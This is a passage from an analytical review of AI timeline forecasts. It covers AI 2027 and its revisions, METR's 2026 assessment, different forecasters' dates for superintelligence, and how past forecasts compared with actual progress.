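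This date is less reliable than its precision suggests. Three months earlier, even the fastest version of the group's model put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. The surviving histories are therefore an unusual minority, and such a large surprise is a reason to doubt the model as well as to update it. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations gave later dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028.

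### *AI 2027* and its revisions

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, which makes it easier to check than a vague prediction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027, takes over the rest of AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. There are two endings, one in which companies keep racing and one in which they slow down.

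The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for all this, but many readers took it for the date by which the group expected it to happen. If a forecaster gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2028 when the scenario appeared. Other members of the team had medians up to the early 2030s and considered the scenario faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

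The group's later forecasts moved both ways. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to help less with research before that point. During 2026 the medians for the automated coder came forward again:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
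| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August medians don't show how unsure the forecasters were. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Eli Lifland, who had worked on the same model and looked at the same data, gave a range from June 2027 to October 2070.

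The group's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found in February that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that pace, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. One critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that the average relied on benchmark scores and data centres, whereas AI's help to researchers had reached only 17% of the prediction. This was a serious objection at the time, because the whole scenario depends on that help. But if METR's later assessment is right, the speed-up from AI in November was five months ahead of the scenario.

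### The forecasts of November 2026

METR published its assessment on 5 November, and several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward within two weeks. In the AI Futures Project's update, every author now expects the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which would match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

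Cotra points out that better models should speed up researchers even more, who would then build better models sooner. If this compounds, she says, a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends heavily on whether progress keeps accelerating. If progress stays at twice its old pace, the next twelve months will bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace, but if the pace doubles every four months from there, they will bring nearly seven. METR's data can't yet show which of these is happening.

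Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He said so in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. On the same podcast in 2023, he gave AI a 15% chance of being able to build a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around the sun) by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

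Patel (2026) also shortened his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could come in 2027. His main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where models went from failing school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel answers that AI companies hardly need this, because they want methods that make training work better and can find many of them by persistently combining known ideas and testing the results. The transformer, for instance, combined ideas that researchers already had, and a friend of his in the field thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.

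One weakness of the analogy is that testing a new training method can cost far more than checking a proof. A reader also told Patel that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that models are limited in most workplaces because they learn poorly on the job, but his forecast depends on AI research being an exception.

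Others have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. His median for full automation is 2040.

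| Forecaster | What arrives | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI equal to top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | superintelligence | about 33% within a year |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
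| Erdil | AI better than any expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | 50% by 2050 |

The early forecasts share much of their evidence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. METR's report was the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project, it was the whole subject of Cotra's post, and Patel also cites it. If METR's estimate is too high, many of these dates will be too early.

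### From general AI to superintelligence

Some of these forecasts are about general AI and others are about superintelligence, and the time between the two is a separate question. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives it unusually full treatment in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long each later development would take:

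| After AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clearly smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI that could produce a century of technology in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |

On his medians, AI will surpass the best human minds before ordinary general AI has finished spreading through offices.

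Alexander expects a short wait mainly because AI has crossed the gap from child to expert within a few years in many fields, and the gap from expert to genius is smaller. He cites how quickly machines went from beating some professionals to beating everyone at chess and Go. This took under two years in Go but nearly nine in chess, from a computer's first tournament win over a grandmaster in 1988 to Kasparov's defeat in 1997. In both games, programs can also learn or search beyond what people know, while it may be harder for a model that learns from human text to surpass the best of that text.

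Some forecasters expect superintelligence to follow general AI within months. In *AI 2027*, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes less than a year. A simple model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, also gives about a year, provided that better software alone can sustain the feedback. Kurzweil left 16 years between his two dates. Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected a longer gap still, with a median estimate of a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty.

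The forecasts depend most on whether AI can keep improving quickly on a fixed stock of computers. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI does all the research, it will probably overcome its own weaknesses fairly soon, including its need for so much data. Erdil sees only a 10% to 20% chance that this kind of self-improvement would get far within three years, because he thinks there is too little evidence for it. He told Patel that this was the main difference between his view and those of Kokotajlo and Christiano.

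People who expect a wait of decades usually assume that progress also needs new chips, factories and practical experience. Alexander describes the possibility that engineers must use one generation of technology widely before they understand enough to invent the next. In that case, no amount of intelligence could fit a century of invention into a year.

Forecasts of the wait between general and superior AI differ partly because forecasters define the two differently. The wait is shorter if general AI is defined strictly, because the count starts later, and it is longer if superior AI has to be more capable. Alexander's median, for example, is four years for AI that outthinks geniuses but ten for AI that could transform technology.

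### How past forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

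| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

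The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score can be only a few doublings from a high one.

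Forecasts for the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there was none.

Famous predictions by individuals have often failed in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five of them by September and counted one as a success, that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. Some of these were more early than wrong, since by 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

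The five predictions and Todd's benchmarks suggest that recent forecasters have expected progress on well-defined tasks to be slower than it was, while prominent people have predicted too early that AI would replace workers or surpass everyone. Both are poor samples, because the predictions were chosen for the attention they drew and the benchmarks cover the things AI companies work hardest to improve. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters, found that all of them had moved their dates earlier in recent years, and considered none of them especially reliable.

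### From benchmarks to a stage with no precedent

A forecaster's good record on benchmarks supports their date for superintelligence less than the number of correct answers suggests. Most of the questions that Todd scored depended on whether the faster trend of 2024 would continue. Anyone who predicted that it would has done well on nearly all of them, but this is close to a single correct prediction, about a trend that was already visible.

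Forecasting superintelligence also requires assuming that the feedback from AI research will stay strong long after AI has taken over the research from people. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 tests this assumption, because people still did part of the research throughout that period. Kokotajlo's success with short-term trends is a good reason to take his forecasts of the automated coder seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about how many times software efficiency can double afterwards.

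The panel that gives 2050 for AGI includes the kinds of forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics and coding, so 2050 is not a safe lower limit. But the date also depends on messy work that is hard to check, where models have improved more slowly. A forecaster who was wrong about FrontierMath by three years can still be right that most office work will take much longer to automate.

The forecasts for 2027 may be hard to score even after the year ends. Nearly all of them assume that nobody slows AI down, so a pause by companies or governments would leave them untested. Definitions are also a problem. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and never defines AGI. The AI Futures Project does define its superhuman researcher, by a choice between having only AI researchers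 and having only human ones. No company is likely to face that choice, so people could still disagree in 2028 about whether the superhuman researcher has arrived.
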